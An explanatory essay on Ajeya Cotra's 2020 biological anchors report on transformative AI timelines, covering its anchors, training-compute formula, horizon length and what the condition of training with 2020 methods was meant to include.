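# What the 2020 biological anchors report assumed about scaling existing machine learning methods

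## The 2020 report and how it turned brain estimates into a date

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (July 2020) forecasts when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. Her report is a working draft in four parts. On the first page, she says that it does not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view and asks readers not to share its key graphics on Facebook or Twitter. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were her technical advisers, but the conclusions are her own. A 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, calls the report the landmark AI forecast of the early 2020s.

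Open Philanthropy wanted the forecast to help it decide how to spend money. Cotra told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that the most important question was whether transformative AI within 10 to 20 years was plausible, with a probability in the tens of percent. If it was, the organisation could fund specific work with existing researchers and institutions. If transformative AI was 40 or more years away, slow projects such as broad education would look better.

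Earlier forecasters had also used the brain to predict when AI would arrive. In the 1990s, by Cotra's account, Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others estimated the brain's computing power and projected the falling price of computers. They expected human-level AI at about the time when a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap, which put it somewhere between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thinks they overlooked the computation needed to find the right program for that computer, which may be vastly more than the computation needed to run it. Most of her report is an estimate of how much computation that search would take.

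### What the forecast measures

Cotra calls AI transformative if it makes economic growth about ten times faster. The world economy, which now doubles roughly every 25 years, would then double every two and a half. Her written definition, quoted in *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines*, also assumes that people use the software wherever it would be profitable.

That definition covers many possible kinds of software, so Cotra narrows the forecast to something she can calculate, the date when some project could afford to train a single "transformative model". Many copies of this model, working across the economy, would produce the tenfold acceleration. She pictures a model that can do a wide range of jobs, better than people at some and worse at others. Its date is a stand-in for the arrival of transformative AI, which could come earlier, for example through a collection of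 specialised systems, or later, if the right data and training environments are missing when the computation becomes affordable.

The report counts computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Because the totals are so large and so uncertain, Cotra works in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10³⁴ FLOP is three orders of magnitude more than 10³¹ FLOP.

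Training a neural network takes much more computation than running it once, because training involves running it on many examples. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the many values that can be changed within it. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky gives the example of a network that learns to tell dogs from cats. It starts in a random state and processes a million labelled photos. After each photo, a training procedure adjusts the network slightly so that it is more likely to get similar photos right. Running the trained network means putting a new photo through it.

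A computer can run the same model fast or slowly, so clock time is a poor measure of how much thinking the model has done. Cotra instead uses the subjective second, which is the amount of processing a model does in place of one second of human thought or experience. In her example, which the research organisation Epoch AI repeats in its 2022 visual summary of the report, a person reads three or four words a second, so a subjective second for a language model is however long it takes to process three or four words. A model that uses a thousand times as many FLOP per second as the brain, but also processes words a thousand times as fast, does about as much computation per subjective second as a person.

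### Computation required and computation affordable

The calculation has two parts. The first is the 2020 training requirement, the least computation needed to train a transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020. Cotra expresses it as a probability distribution, which she told Filan spans about 22 orders of magnitude. The second part is how much computation some project could afford in a given year.

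According to Epoch AI, the report assumes that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, making it roughly a thousand times cheaper after 25 years, and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude. It assumes that the largest budget for a training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Cotra used megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project as a guide for that ceiling. The report also assumes that the amount of computation required falls over time as researchers find more efficient algorithms. The forecast for any year is the chance that the amount of computation a developer could afford is at least as large as the amount required.

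These trends have a large gap to close. Karnofsky estimated that training a model ten times the size of a human brain, on tasks where each attempt takes days, weeks or months of thinking, would cost about a million trillion dollars at current prices, far more than all the wealth in the world.

According to Epoch AI's summary, the method gives about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median year is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid implying more precision than she had. The method treats computation as the limiting factor, which could be wrong. Karnofsky points out that a project might have the money for a huge number of attempts at a task but no practical way to set them up.

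### The six anchors

Nobody could measure the 2020 training requirement directly, so Cotra looked for biological quantities that might resemble it, which she calls anchors, and adjusted each for the state of machine learning in 2020. She then gave each anchor a weight equal to her probability that the true minimum requirement is close to that anchor's estimate.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
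|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to about age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized neural network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's processing rate, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized neural network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
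| Long horizon | Brain-sized neural network, feedback after weeks to decades | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | Above the evolution anchor | 10% |

(Some of the figures in Epoch AI's summary differ slightly. The table follows Cotra's own text.)

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to compute. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and takes a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach its most productive age, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. That is only ten times the compute DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft. Cotra raised the estimate by a factor of 1,000, partly because machine learning needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model released in 2020, had processed about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading and was still much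 less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. The other reason was that things people build tend to cost far more to manufacture than their natural counterparts.

Cotra then moved it again, to 10²⁸, reasoning that if 10²³ FLOP or a few orders of magnitude more were enough to train a transformative model, some company would probably have done so already. AlphaStar's training run had used about 10²³ FLOP and cost roughly $1 million. She therefore gave essentially no probability to anything below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of anything between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution, about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and very little of the others.

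The evolution anchor, at the high end, estimates the computation needed to redo natural selection from the first nervous systems. Cotra assumes about 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution, with an average of 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with about the computing power of a nematode worm, or 10⁴ FLOP per second. Multiplying these gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. Most of the inputs are no better than guesses, and she says she spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

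Cotra thinks evolution's total is probably enough because machine learning seems more efficient than natural selection. The whole AlphaStar run used less computation than animal brains used in one second of evolutionary history. If machine learning were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as a tiny primitive jellyfish. Cotra therefore places only 10% of the weight beyond the evolution anchor. She assumes that this 10% corresponds to no transformative AI this century, which lowers the long-run forecast.

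The genome anchor differs from the others in starting from the human genome, which holds about 750 million bytes. Evolution searched over genomes, which are far smaller than finished brains, so researchers might also be able to train something small that expands into something large. Cotra doubted that anyone could design such an architecture quickly, because the networks of 2020 did at most about a hundred operations per parameter at each step and this one would have to do millions. She found the genome more useful as a hint about how much of a model's training has to involve slow feedback.

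Cotra told Filan that the weights on the anchors were the most "subjective and fraught" part of the exercise, and that almost all the criticism she had received was about them. She had tried weighting every anchor equally, and had also tried dropping all but the three neural network anchors. Neither changed the median much, which is some reassurance about the headline date. But equal weights did change the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years, and Open Philanthropy cared most about the early end of the distribution.

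### The training formula

Three of the anchors, with 65% of the weight between them, assume an ordinary neural network of roughly brain size. For these Cotra estimates the training requirement with a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the computation the model does per subjective second. H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per training example. P is the number of parameters, and K × Pᵅ is the number of examples that a model with P parameters needs. So the formula multiplies the computation per second by the number of seconds per example and the number of examples.

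F is based on the brain. Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had investigated how much computation it would take to match one, and his central estimate was about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The estimate starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one to ten FLOP. Computation inside the neurons probably adds little, since there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. The usual objection is that the brain must do more computation than this estimate counts.

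Cotra then adjusts for the differences between a brain and a machine. A transformative model would not have to do everything a person can, which might reduce the computation it needs by a factor of ten. But engineered things are often worse than their evolved counterparts, as cameras are worse than eyes. She estimates that this disadvantage increases the computation needed by roughly a factor of 100. Together, these adjustments give a model that uses ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second.

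Cotra derives P, the number of parameters, from F. Typical networks use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input they process, and Cotra expects that a model could match human speed by processing between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second. These ranges allow 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She centres her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

The exponent α describes how fast the number of examples needed grows with the size of the model, and Cotra's central value is about 0.8. Doubling the parameters therefore requires about 1.7 times as many examples. A bigger model also takes more computation to run on each example, so a model ten times larger takes about 60 times as much computation to train.

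### Effective horizon length

That leaves H, the effective horizon length, which Cotra calls her biggest source of uncertainty. It is the amount of subjective time a training example takes to show whether the model did better or worse. When a language model predicts the next word, the feedback is immediate. In StarCraft it may come after ten minutes of play, and on a hard problem from a mathematics textbook it might come after an hour, when the student checks the answer. For an animal under natural selection, the feedback is whether it reproduces, which takes a good part of its life. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* describes the same idea as the length of a task's feedback loops, which it says can differ by up to eight orders of magnitude between balancing a pole on one's hand and running a company.

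H multiplies everything else in the formula, so that whole difference would go straight into the cost of training. Cotra considers values from one subjective second to a billion, and splits the range into three equal parts on a logarithmic scale. Short horizons run up to about 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds. Medium ones run from there to about 12 days, with a median of 8.8 hours. Long ones go up to 32 years, with a median of about one year. (The report prints 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long range as well, but only 12 days is consistent with a median of a year.)

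Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from how quickly people learn. A model that could take over much of the economy, or do the hardest parts of science, would have to learn new skills on the job about as efficiently as a person. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts every parameter slightly after each batch of examples and needs vastly more experience than people do. Cotra doubted that researchers would soon write a much better procedure by hand. She thought they would more likely have to use gradient descent to produce a model that is itself a good learner, which is called meta-learning. Evolution seems to have selected animals for that ability over generations that lasted months or years. Finding out which of two similar models is the better learner might also take months or years of subjective time.

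The argument is plausible but leaves a lot of room for disagreement, and Cotra herself puts twice as much weight on medium horizons as on long ones. A long task may be a series of short ones. Karnofsky gives the example of writing an essay. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence can perhaps write the whole essay by repeating that step, without a million attempts at complete essays. He says the report's reviewers found its treatment of this question the most contentious part of the analysis.

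Most real tasks also mix quick skills with slow ones, so H is a kind of average. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 learned to beat strong human players with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts around twenty, largely because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy. Nobody knows what the average would be for a transformative model. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fixed share of the training examples goes to the quickest skills, the same share of what is left goes to the next quickest, and so on up to skills that take decades to test. The effective horizon is 15 subjective minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 subjective years if it is 20%. She had no evidence to say which was closer to the truth.

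### A worked example: learning new video games

Cotra applies the formula to a smaller problem. In 2020 nobody had trained a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does, and she wanted to know whether the cost of training alone might explain why.

A person needs a few hours to get good at a new game, so she sets H at one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. For the size of the model she looks to animals. Mice can learn fairly complex new behaviour, and the evidence for smaller animals is less clear, so she assumes something larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's: 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the calculation is

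3,600 × 10¹¹ × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The last two factors give the number of examples, about 65 billion, each an hour long. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which Cotra considers optimistic for 2020, the training run would cost $200 million. It is not surprising that nobody had paid that much for a model that learns video games. (Anyone who checks the original will find 10¹¹ in the final bracket, where the number of parameters belongs. That is a slip. It would make the answer about 17 times larger, and only 3 × 10⁹ gives the total that Cotra reports.)

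Cotra uses the same case to test the genome anchor. Mice and people have genomes of nearly the same size. If genome size determined the number of hour-long training examples needed, 750 million would be enough, and the cost would drop to a few million dollars. Researchers had already tried various kinds of meta-learning without getting anything like this, which she counts as substantial evidence against that anchor. The inference depends on her guess that a network smaller than a mouse's brain could learn new games at all.

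With the central values for a brain-sized model (10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and a horizon of 32 seconds) and the same K and α, the formula gives about 2 × 10³² FLOP, some twenty times the table's short-horizon median of 10³¹. Cotra calculated the medians by sampling from a distribution for each quantity and combining the samples, so they need not match the result of multiplying the middle values together.

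### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out long working before it answers. Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at a task and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds a bend around 2024 in the trend of how long a task AI systems can complete, and connects it with test-time compute, the computation a trained model uses while it works on a problem. Cotra's model had no measure of test-time compute, though the retrospective judges the effect probably too small to explain much of the error in her dates. The effect matters more for the meaning of her requirement, which counts the computation that goes into training and takes the algorithms of 2020 as given. A reasoning model owes part of its ability to a kind of training that became widespread only later, and part to the extra computation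 it uses on every question. Whether the 2020 figure already allows for such a system depends on what Cotra meant to hold fixed.

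## What the report meant by training with 2020 methods

Before she weights the anchors in Part 3, Cotra asks which of them best represents "the minimum required amount of computation given 2020 architectures and algorithms", which is the working definition of the 2020 training requirement. Elsewhere she also assumes that researchers get a few years to work out how to use the computation, and that they have whatever data and training environments they need. Each assumption affects which later inventions the 2020 figure already allows for.

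### The cheapest run that would work

The requirement is the least compute that any training run would need to produce a transformative model. Suppose training would succeed with feedback about once a year, using 10³⁸ FLOP, and also with feedback every half minute, using 10³¹ FLOP. The requirement is then 10³¹ FLOP, and the run that uses ten million times more compute doesn't affect it.

Cotra puts only 15% weight on long horizons, but her probability that a long-horizon run would be enough is about 80%, because it includes every case in which a run using less compute would also be enough. She can see how someone might put that figure nearer to a third, but not much lower. Her probability for a run on the scale of evolution is 90%, and she thinks 75% would be defensible.

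Defining the requirement as a minimum also leaves the training method open. If someone shows that a team in 2020 could have trained the model with a trick Cotra never thought of, her estimate was too high, but the trick still falls within her definition.

### A few years of work

In Part 3, Cotra twice judges a hypothesis by whether researchers could make it work with about two to five years of effort, a figure she takes from her definition of "technical difficulty" in Part 1. She also calls the span of computation around an anchor a "range of technical difficulty" in a passage Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. So "technical difficulty" seems to mean the amount of computation researchers would need if they had a few years to learn how to use it.

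Cotra told Filan that her analysis assumes that if enough computation were "just dropped on us today", then "within a few years, we could figure out how to train a transformative model". Anyone who gives that assumption only a 10% chance of being true will get at most a 10% chance of transformative AI this century from her model. Cotra agreed that algorithmic breakthroughs might come and would make her dates too late, but she claimed that transformative AI doesn't require one.

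A laboratory that received 10³⁴ FLOP in July 2020 would have needed some time to prepare, because it would have had no software that could use that much computation and no experience of training anything on that scale. But if the preparation time were unlimited, researchers could invent any new methods they liked before they started, and the restriction to 2020 methods would be meaningless.

The allowance covers the time needed to work out the method, not the time the training run takes. Filan pointed out that 10³⁰ FLOP on a machine doing 10²⁰ FLOP per second would take about 10⁵ days, or nearly 300 years. Cotra answered that developers can often process examples in parallel. With 100 million examples, for instance, it may work best to process 100,000 at a time and make only 1,000 successive adjustments to the model. She thought this would probably be enough for the low and middle parts of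 her range. She was unsure about the evolution anchor and the longest horizons, and her report had only a brief section on the matter.

Taken literally, the allowance means the computation could become affordable a few years before anyone finishes the model. Researchers would probably shorten that delay by preparing while computation was still getting cheaper.

### Data and environments

Cotra assigns the last 10% of the weight to the possibility that no anchor would work, "even given access to the requisite data and environments". The requirement is therefore the amount of computation needed if everything else is supplied, including text, simulated worlds and human feedback. She expects simulating a world to take much less computation than running the model inside it, so the environments should add little to the total.

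One commenter on Karnofsky's post thought this was the weakest part of the report. The commenter argued that GPT-3's developers were lucky because a model can learn to predict the next word from ordinary text, which exists in huge quantities, but nobody knows what data would teach a transformative model its skills. Another commenter replied that money can usually buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on computation for one training run could spend a tenth as much on 2,000 trained professionals, at $100,000 a year each for five years, to build environments and collect examples. The first commenter answered that most existing datasets look easy to make because people have made the easy ones.

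Cotra's wording excludes the risk of a severe data shortage from her 10%, although the commenter who defended the report also thought the 10% included it. She deals with data later, when she turns the affordability of computation into a date for transformative AI, and says the probability should come down "by some amount" in case datasets and environments are missing. A data shortage could therefore make her dates wrong without making the 2020 requirement wrong.

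### Anchors as amounts of computation

In a footnote to the same 10%, Cotra says that she interprets the anchors broadly. She counts an anchor as having worked out if researchers come up with any training run whose computation is "squarely in-distribution" for it. The run "does not necessarily have to look like the sketches" in her report.

The report gives several examples of how a developer might reach the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP. The developer could train a model a hundred times larger than the report's central estimate with the usual amount of data for its size, a smaller model with far more data, or a model that grows during training, as animals' brains grew over evolutionary history. For the lifetime anchor, the report describes a small model that gets feedback every one to ten subjective seconds and a brain-sized model that learns about as efficiently as a child. None of these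 examples requires simulating the history of life or imitating a childhood.

In another passage that Karnofsky quotes, she goes further. She assumes that each anchor has a fairly broad space of "unknown unknown" paths with about the same technical difficulty, and she treats the path she describes as an illustration. So training a brain-sized network with feedback every few hours is only one way to use 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

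This flexibility makes the anchors hard to tell apart afterwards. A run of 10³⁴ FLOP would be consistent with both the genome anchor, whose median is 3 × 10³³, and the medium-horizon anchor. A real training run could count for or against the combined distribution, but it would provide little evidence about whether 10% was the right weight for the genome anchor.

The other conditions still apply. Suppose a developer in 2040 trains a transformative model with 10³¹ FLOP, using ideas that nobody could have worked out by 2025. That amount of compute would fall within the short-horizon range, but the compute required with 2020 methods might still have been thousands of times higher.

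### Three readings of the 2020 condition

People who write about the report describe the 2020 condition in at least three ways:

- the models of 2020, made larger
- any method known in 2020
- any method that a strong team could have worked out from 2020 knowledge within a few years

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, argued against the narrowest version of this assumption. In a passage quoted by Karnofsky, Yudkowsky imagined scaling up the "exact GPT architecture" to human size and training it with current gradient descent. He mostly expected it to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky replied that he did not literally expect the exact architecture to work either, but that "something not too far off would be a strong contender".

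Karnofsky then adds "decades more time to produce new innovations and environments". He allows much more time than Cotra's two to five years because he is defending a claim about when transformative AI will arrive. He thinks that by the time this brute-force method becomes affordable, somebody will probably have found a way to make it work or something better. Those decades of innovation help bring about transformative AI, but they are not part of the 2020 requirement.

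Most summaries refer to methods known in 2020. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* discusses how much computation it would take "using 2020 machine learning architectures and algorithms". *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which runs a forecasting tournament's predictions through Cotra's model, refers to "machine learning architectures available in 2020". *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* uses the phrase "2020 algorithms". Epoch AI also comes close to the narrowest version when it contrasts other paths to transformative AI with "scaling 2020 algorithms and architectures". These abbreviations are reasonable, but they leave out the few years of research.

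Cotra's own short descriptions are no more precise. In one, she says the requirement is for training with "contemporary ML methods". But when she has to decide whether something is possible, she allows for a few more years of research. For example, she considers the possibility that stochastic gradient descent could never find a transformative model. She says this would push the requirement above her long-horizon estimate only if "other optimization techniques researchers could design in a few years of effort" also failed, so 2020 methods can include an optimiser that nobody had written in July 2020.

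The limit of a few years can also exclude part of what already known methods could eventually achieve. Cotra lists several ways to train a model for long tasks with quicker feedback, all of them familiar in 2020. She expects that using them fully would take a lot of infrastructure and know-how, so they are more likely to bring horizons down to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She says a more accurate forecasting model would raise the probability of short horizons over time.

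The version that allows a few years of further work fits Cotra's text best, because it explains both the optimiser that did not yet exist and the familiar technique that was not yet ready. Cotra had to judge what a team could have worked out in that time in several cases in Part 3.

### A network as small as a genome

On one interpretation of the genome anchor, researchers starting in 2020 would have two to five years to design a network that has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes but does as much computation as a brain. Cotra has doubts about this, mainly because of how much the researchers would need to know.

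The designers of an ordinary network need to know very little about how brains work, because training fills in the details. If they cut the number of parameters by a factor of about a million, they have to supply much of the structure themselves, which is far closer to ordinary programming. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, was built this way. It did a huge amount of calculation and learned only some of the values it used to judge positions, but its programmers only had to deal with a game that has a few fixed rules.

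Cotra also notes that researchers had not found a compact design of this kind, although they had every reason to. Models with fewer parameters need fewer training examples, so such a design would have saved a lot of money on language models, game players and image classifiers. To find one, researchers would have to learn how the genome directs brain growth and copy the process, or invent something equally good without that knowledge. Cotra told Filan that related attempts, such as neural architecture search, in which a program looks for a good network design, did not seem to have worked very well when she looked into them. She gave the anchor less weight because "we don't make models like that".

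Even with the right architecture, there was little evidence that gradient descent could find good parameters for it. Gradient descent might take a less direct path to a good solution, or researchers might have to train without gradients altogether. In either case, the number of training examples needed would probably grow faster with model size than it does for ordinary networks.

Cotra's 10% weight on the genome anchor is based more on her other use of the genome, as a hint about how much slow feedback an ordinary network needs.

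### Learning as quickly as a person

Professional StarCraft or Dota players train for a few years, but by Cotra's figures, AlphaStar trained on about 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft and OpenAI's Dota program on about 7,000 subjective years. She suggests that people learn faster because they can reason about what a particular experience implies, whereas gradient descent applies the same kind of update to every example. Researchers had used gradient descent for decades without making it dramatically better in this respect, so she doubted that anyone would soon write a human-like learner by hand.

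For one version of the lifetime anchor to hold, a brain-sized model would have to beat the existing trends in data requirements by a huge margin, and researchers would have to find out how within two to five years. Some people had told Cotra that a model learning everything a person learns might do much better than current models, because it would pick up the basics quickly and then teach itself. She was not convinced. She told Filan that it would take "a real break from how machine learning works", and there was not much time for one.

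That objection weakens with more time. Cotra mentioned a version of her model in which the chance of knowing how to make the lifetime anchor work rises over time, using 5% in 2020 and 50% by 2080 as an illustration. She did not build that version, partly because she would have had to make up the rate of change and partly because she did not think breakthroughs were an important factor.

With meta-learning, Cotra's alternative, gradient descent finds the efficient learner, and researchers do not need to understand how it works. The 2020 condition therefore limits only what researchers have to design. Training with 2020 methods could still produce a model containing a learning algorithm too sophisticated for anyone to have written in 2020.

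Cotra sketches one way to do this, in which many copies of a model compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds for subjective years at a time, and the training procedure rewards whatever makes them succeed. The main ingredients already existed. OpenAI had trained small teams of agents to play hide-and-seek, and the agents had developed strategies and counter-strategies that nobody taught them. But nobody had run anything like it for long enough, with large enough models, to produce a general learner.

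Meta-learning was also unproven. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its input, but Cotra had the impression that these were mostly tasks a person would already know how to do and could finish in under a minute. She still thought 2020 methods could probably achieve human-like learning with enough computation, but she counted the lack of meta-learning results as evidence against the genome anchor.

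The difference is cost. In Cotra's video-game example, the training run costs $200 million for an ordinary network but only a few million if the size of the genome is what matters. She infers that knowledge is missing when an experiment is cheap and still nobody succeeds, but she infers very little when it is too expensive to try. This is sensible, but it relies heavily on her cost estimates. If $200 million was much too high, the failures of meta-learning should have made her more doubtful about 2020 methods in general.

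### Mixture-of-experts models

Some designs that existed in 2020 did not fit the pattern Cotra extrapolated from. One is the mixture-of-experts model, which contains many separate sub-networks and sends each input through only a few of them, so it can have a very large number of parameters without using most of them at any one step. Cotra mentions GShard, a translation model Google described in June 2020, as an example.

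Researchers had already built GShard, so including it doesn't require guessing what they could work out in a few years. If a transformative model of this type would have taken the least computation to train, that amount is the 2020 requirement. Someone who thinks the report is about a larger GPT-3 would have to exclude such a model, because GShard, unlike GPT-3, uses only some of its parameters on each input.

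In Cotra's formula, the number of training examples grows with the number of parameters, so adding parameters increases the computation needed for training even if the model rarely uses them. She expects researchers instead to get more computation out of each parameter. The formula treats all parameters alike, but whether a rarely used parameter needs as much data as a frequently used one is an empirical question.

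### What carried over from existing models

The neural network anchors use three things from 2020 machine learning: the ratio of computation to parameters, the way data requirements grow with model size, and gradient descent as the search method.

Most networks use between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, or one run of the network on one input. In the simplest networks, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Image networks do more computation per parameter, and a few exceed 100 FLOP, but Cotra thought they were a poor guide to a transformative model. Within each type of network, the ratio of FLOP to parameters stays about the same as the network grows.

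Her range of 0.1 to 10 forward passes per subjective second comes from comparisons with people. Synapses in the brain fire about 0.1 to 2 times a second. People speak about 2.5 words a second and read about four, which suggests a few passes a second for a model that handles one piece of a word at a time. Human reaction times of 100 to 250 milliseconds suggest four to ten passes a second.

The assumed growth in data comes mainly from a 2020 study of language models by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. Cotra told Filan that the study covered models from 100,000 to a billion parameters, and that GPT-3 then extended the pattern to 175 billion. A later study of models that handle both text and images found a similar exponent with a different constant. Her central estimate for a transformative model is 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 has. That is a long way to extend a curve,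 especially one tested on only a few kinds of model, and she gave it wide error bars.

Cotra admitted that gradient descent might get stuck on a mediocre solution, since there could be astronomically many of these for every transformative one. She saw no strong reason to expect this, because simple versions of the method had already produced many useful models, especially in language. Her estimates also implied that the models of 2020 should be only somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which did not seem obviously wrong to her.

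She deliberately did not take the horizon length from existing models. In 2015, she told Filan, programs that played Atari games looked about seven seconds ahead, and by 2020 the programs for StarCraft and Dota were looking minutes ahead. Harder and more realistic tasks seemed likely to require looking further still. She was more willing to assume that feedback would stay about as noisy as before. If an image classifier gets feedback on only a tenth of its answers, it needs more images, but it can process them all at once. A robot learning to make coffee has to finish one step before it can start the next, even if the feedback at the end is perfectly clear.

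These regularities help estimate the requirement, but a training run that departs from them can still meet the definition. The anchors with lower compute estimates each require at least one of the assumptions behind the long-horizon estimate to be false. The evolution anchor allows for models much larger than the brain, data requirements that grow faster than expected, or even longer horizons.

The estimate also depends less on the year 2020 than the name "2020 training requirement" suggests. Filan asked whether Cotra would have produced much the same estimate in a different decade, and she agreed that the method is "kind of timeless". The basic argument about the brain's computing power would have worked at any time since about 1950. Theorists had also long expected data requirements to grow roughly in line with model size.

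Her comparison of cameras with eyes helps tie the estimate to 2020, since the best cameras of 1960 would have compared much worse. She also made the range for the size of a transformative model wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress, in either direction, would not change the overall picture much. According to Epoch AI, she assumes that efficiency doubles every two to three years, so five years of progress improves it by a factor of about three to six. That is very little in a distribution that covers 22 orders of magnitude, so the two-to-five-year allowance hardly changes the forecast. But it can affect whether a particular later invention counts as a 2020 method.

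## Training methods the report already counted as available

The July 2020 report already included several techniques that became central to later AI systems. In Part 3, Cotra lists ways to teach a model long tasks without making it wait until the end of each one for any feedback. Nearly all of them lower the effective horizon length, H, which is an input to her formula.

The possible saving is enormous. The median requirement is 10³⁸ FLOP for the long-horizon anchor and 10³¹ for the short-horizon anchor, a difference of a factor of ten million. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that reduces the cost from a billion trillion dollars to $100 trillion, which is still more than the world economy produced in 2020. (H by itself accounts for a factor of about a million, since the median horizon falls from a year to 32 seconds. Cotra's medians are approximate, and lie ten times further apart than that.)

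The long-horizon anchor assumes that none of these shortcuts works. The short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors, which together have half the total weight, assume either that some of these shortcuts work or that a model can transform the economy without planning far ahead.

### Feedback from people

The simplest shortcut is imitation. A developer records experts at work and trains the model to behave in ways that are hard to distinguish from theirs. The results of a business decision may take years to appear, but the training procedure can check immediately whether the model did what the expert did.

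People can also rate the model's actions, and the ratings serve as the score in reinforcement learning. This works for long tasks if the raters know which actions tend to turn out well. Cotra compares it to raising small children, who mostly want approval in the moment. Adults can give that approval for homework and tooth-brushing, which bring benefits much later.

Both methods need human work, but perhaps not much. Recognising good behaviour may take far fewer parameters than producing it. If so, a modest number of human ratings would be enough to train a small second network, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate the large model's behaviour. The developer could then use the reward model to score the large model as often as necessary. The large model would need as many examples as before, but people would have to rate only a few of them.

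Customer service is the report's main illustration. The developer trains a language model on internet text, then on transcripts of service calls, and then lets it answer real calls with a person ready to step in. Reinforcement learning on predicted ratings improves the model further. Developers later trained chatbots in much the same order. The horizon is at most the length of a call, usually a few minutes, but Cotra expects it to be much shorter because much of the training teaches the model to write sensible English, where feedback comes with every word.

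### Code that passes its tests

By 2020, programmers could already use tools that suggested what code to type next. One of them, TabNine, was a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model with extra training on about two million files of code. Cotra thought short-horizon reinforcement learning could improve such tools. The reward could depend on what human reviewers think of the code and on whether it compiles, runs without errors, and passes unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a piece of code gives the right results. She added that these tests "may sometimes be partially written by a version of the model itself".

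This anticipates a good deal of later practice, but she discussed it only as a way to speed up routine coding. Such coding was one example of the work that she thought short-horizon training could automate or make much more efficient, and she estimated that this work made up more than 5% of all economically valuable labour. She did not say that rewards of this kind would be enough to produce a transformative model.

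Unit tests also have a limited effect on the horizon because, even if they run in a moment, the model has to write the code first. If writing it takes a week of subjective time and the tests work only on the finished program, H is a week. Tests for each part of the program would shorten H.

AI systems do very well on software tasks whose results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that they can complete tasks of this kind about 20 times longer than those they can complete in the standard test suite of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Training may not explain the whole gap, since these tasks are also easy to split into pieces.

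### Long behaviour from short training

A model might also learn a long skill from short versions of it. Suppose a developer trains a large model to add one-digit numbers, two-digit numbers and so on. The most natural way to do well on all of these sums is to learn the rules of arithmetic, which would let the model add numbers of any length. H then depends on the sums used in training, even if the model can eventually solve much longer ones. Cotra expects some of this to happen in general, because people can plan more than a generation ahead even though natural selection never gave them feedback over periods that long.

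Other long behaviours may be so simple that a model needs very few examples of them. In Cotra's illustration, an agent has to control a complicated body and gets a reward only if it moves left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move at all is hard, but the feedback is quick. Learning to keep going left takes 10,000 steps per attempt, but there is almost nothing to learn. With N short examples and M long ones, the average horizon is

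(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M).

A million short examples and a hundred long ones average about two steps. Cotra is unsure how well this describes real training, or whether it makes sense to divide a model's capacity among separate skills.

Some valuable work has a shorter horizon to begin with. For example, a venture capitalist makes fairly independent decisions about which companies to invest in. In other cases, the model acts only at the start, and the consequences unfold without it. Waiting for them adds little to H, because simulating them takes much less compute than running the model.

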